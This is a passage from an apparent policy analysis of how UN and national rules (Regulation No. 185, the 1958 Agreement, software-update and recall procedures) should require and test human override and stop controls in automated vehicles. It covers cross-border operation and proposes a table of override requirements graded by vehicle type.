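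China's delegate told GRVA in January that the national rule builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. Manufacturers will care more about those provisions than about the shared text. If China fixed the override button's position or the time allowed for a response, a manufacturer would have to build a separate Chinese version or use one design that met the strictest market's rules. A small car company would probably choose the single design because it would have fewer cars over which to spread the cost of a second. China could then influence override designs in other countries without winning a vote in Geneva.

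### The same car at a land border

Suppose the robotaxi operates in Geneva and a passenger asks to go to Annemasse, a few kilometres away in France. If both countries apply No. 185, the approval allows dealers to sell the model in either one. The car would still need France's permission to drive itself there because, as with the taxi from Kehl to Strasbourg, one country's permission doesn't apply in another.

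Without French permission, the passenger has to change cars at the border. Someone in a dual-mode car could take the wheel and drive across, but a car without manual controls needs both countries' agreement for a trip that any ordinary taxi can make.

A draft UN rule on lamps shows how a car could adapt to different national rules. Under the draft, as described by GlobalAutoRegs, a turquoise lamp to signal to other road users that the ADS is driving would come on automatically in any country that requires it and stay off in any that prohibits it.

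When a self-driving car crosses a border, its software could change some features of the override, such as the language of the car's announcements or which police service can send it orders. But software can't add a steering wheel, a stop button or an outside brake release. Neighbouring countries that want cars to cross should therefore agree on the hardware first.

Neighboring countries should also require the same action from a passenger who wants to request a stop. If it takes one press in Geneva and two across the French border in Annemasse, a passenger who crosses the border could be as unsure how to request a stop as someone in an unfamiliar car.

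### Testing, production and software updates

Enforcement has to continue after approval, since an override that passes the test can later fail because of a badly made part, a software update or a situation that nobody tested.

The approval test may be missing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, while some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An amendment that required "prompt" acknowledgement of a stop request would add to the problem unless it specified how to test it.

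Responsibility can also be unclear when one company makes the ADS and another builds the car. The UK has examined whether authorities could approve an ADS as a separate unit, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every model. But a stop request passes through the carmaker's button and wiring to the supplier's software. Both companies' parts could pass their separate checks and the button could still fail to stop the car, so someone has to test the complete car.

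Production checks test whether the cars leaving the factory match the approved design. Under the 1958 Agreement, the authority must confirm before approval that the manufacturer has adequate controls, and must normally review them at least once every three years. Inspectors may pick samples at random, and if the results look doubtful, they send samples for physical tests. These checks should catch defects such as a stiff button or a faulty sensor.

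Three years is far too long for software, because an update could change every car in the fleet overnight and no factory inspection would detect it. Suppose a car passes its test by yielding to the driver after 0.2 seconds, and an update meant to prevent accidental overrides raises the delay to one second. At 130 km/h, the car would then travel another 29 metres before yielding.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates and the systems manufacturers use to manage them. The agenda for November 2025 included a new series of amendments to it, and the group working on No. 185 has listed updates as a topic for future work. The safest approach would be to record the override's force, delay and response as part of the approval. A manufacturer would then have to repeat the override tests before releasing each update and return to the authority if a result changed.

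The Netherlands has proposed a lighter approach for AI in vehicles, in which authorities check the manufacturer's process for developing and changing its models instead of approving each update. This makes sense for a driving model that improves every few weeks, but it is a poor fit for an override, because override tests are short and a failure could leave nobody able to stop the car.

Some makers now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from reading the camera images to choosing a path. Japan warned the working group that such systems make it hard to explain or reproduce a car's behavior. If the same model also handles the stop button, retraining it to drive better could change how the car responds when a passenger presses the button. A separate override program would be easier to test and could stay unchanged while the driving model improves.

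### Recalls and crash data

Suppose a German authority approved a robotaxi model, and an inspector in Japan finds that its stop button fails in cold weather. Under the 1958 Agreement, Japan notifies the German authority, which must tell the other countries and get the fault corrected. If the manufacturer hasn't corrected it within three months, the authority must suspend or withdraw the approval, though it can allow up to three more months if no country applying the regulation objects.

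To protect passengers while it waits, Japan may prohibit the sale and use of the affected cars until the fault is fixed, provided it has first considered the effect on safety. This power covers only cars that break the rules. If the button worked as approved but Japan thought the approved response was too slow, Japan would have to negotiate or seek an amendment.

Germany's duty to notify doesn't extend to the United States or China, which are outside the 1958 Agreement. US law requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety recalls abroad of vehicles similar to those they sell in the US. Countries also exchange information about defects and recalls through the UN forum, but the forum can't order a recall. A fault in one worldwide fleet could therefore lead to a ban in Japan, a recall in the United States and a delay elsewhere.

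Regulators also need data on overrides that worked badly without breaking a rule. The UN regulations require manufacturers to monitor their cars and report serious events. The Alliance objects that this would duplicate existing US reports, and that a reporting threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who asks a pharmacy for a bandage. Both complaints are reasonable. Using one form for the common override reports suggested earlier would avoid the duplication, and the form could also record when the car responded and what happened next.

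Crashes are too rare for regulators to rely on them alone to spot unsafe overrides. European Commission researchers tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study wasn't about overrides, but regulators could use the same measurement to check whether cars often come too close to others just after a person takes over.

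### A rule graded by vehicle type

A common rule could require an override in every car while allowing its design to vary. The table is a sketch, and its time limits are starting points for tests, since no study has established the right values.

| Vehicle | Required override | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver can always steer, brake or switch the system off | The car yields to a 50 N pull on the wheel, and braking cancels the speed control |
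| Level 3 | Steering and braking take precedence, except when the input would cause an imminent collision | The car yields to a 50 N pull lasting 0.2 seconds on a clear track, then repeats the test with a dummy motorcycle alongside |
| Dual-mode, driving without supervision | Any occupant can request a stop, and manual controls work once the car is stationary | At 50 km/h, the car acknowledges the request within one second, says where it will stop and stops there |
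| No manual controls | A stop button within reach of every seat, and an outside control for emergency crews | The stop test succeeds with the mobile connection cut, and a firefighter new to the model can move the car within two minutes |
| Driverless fleet | The operator can stop any car, and an emergency authority can close an area | In an unannounced drill, all cars able to move leave the area within the time limit |

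Adopting the table would require several amendments, because separate UN Regulations cover Level 2 and Level 3 cars. Different groups of countries apply those regulations, so one amendment could pass while another failed. The fleet drill tests an operator rather than a vehicle design, so it belongs in national licensing rules.

Regulators would disagree about the fixed tests. NHTSA needs objective measurements, while No. 185 relies mainly on safety cases. With fixed tests alone, a manufacturer could tune its car to yield on the test track, and the car could still handle a real emergency badly. The rule should require both, with the tests as a minimum and the safety case covering situations the tests leave out.

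Manufacturers would probably accept the Level 2 row, which mostly repeats existing law, but resist a standard button because they prefer performance requirements to design requirements. Both UN agreements also favour performance requirements, but only "wherever appropriate". The stop button's position and symbol are a reasonable exception, because a frightened passenger needs to be able to find it.

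Some safety groups would object to the Level 3 row. ETSC and its partners want the ADS to check that a person is in position, looking at the road and responding properly before it gives up control. The 50 N test has no such check, so it raises the earlier dilemma between letting a half-awake person steer and blocking an alert one. A compromise would let the pull take effect at once while the ADS supports the steering for a few more seconds, withdrawing as the driver steadies the car. ETSC and its partners already propose a gradual transfer of this kind, but it would start only after the ADS permits it.
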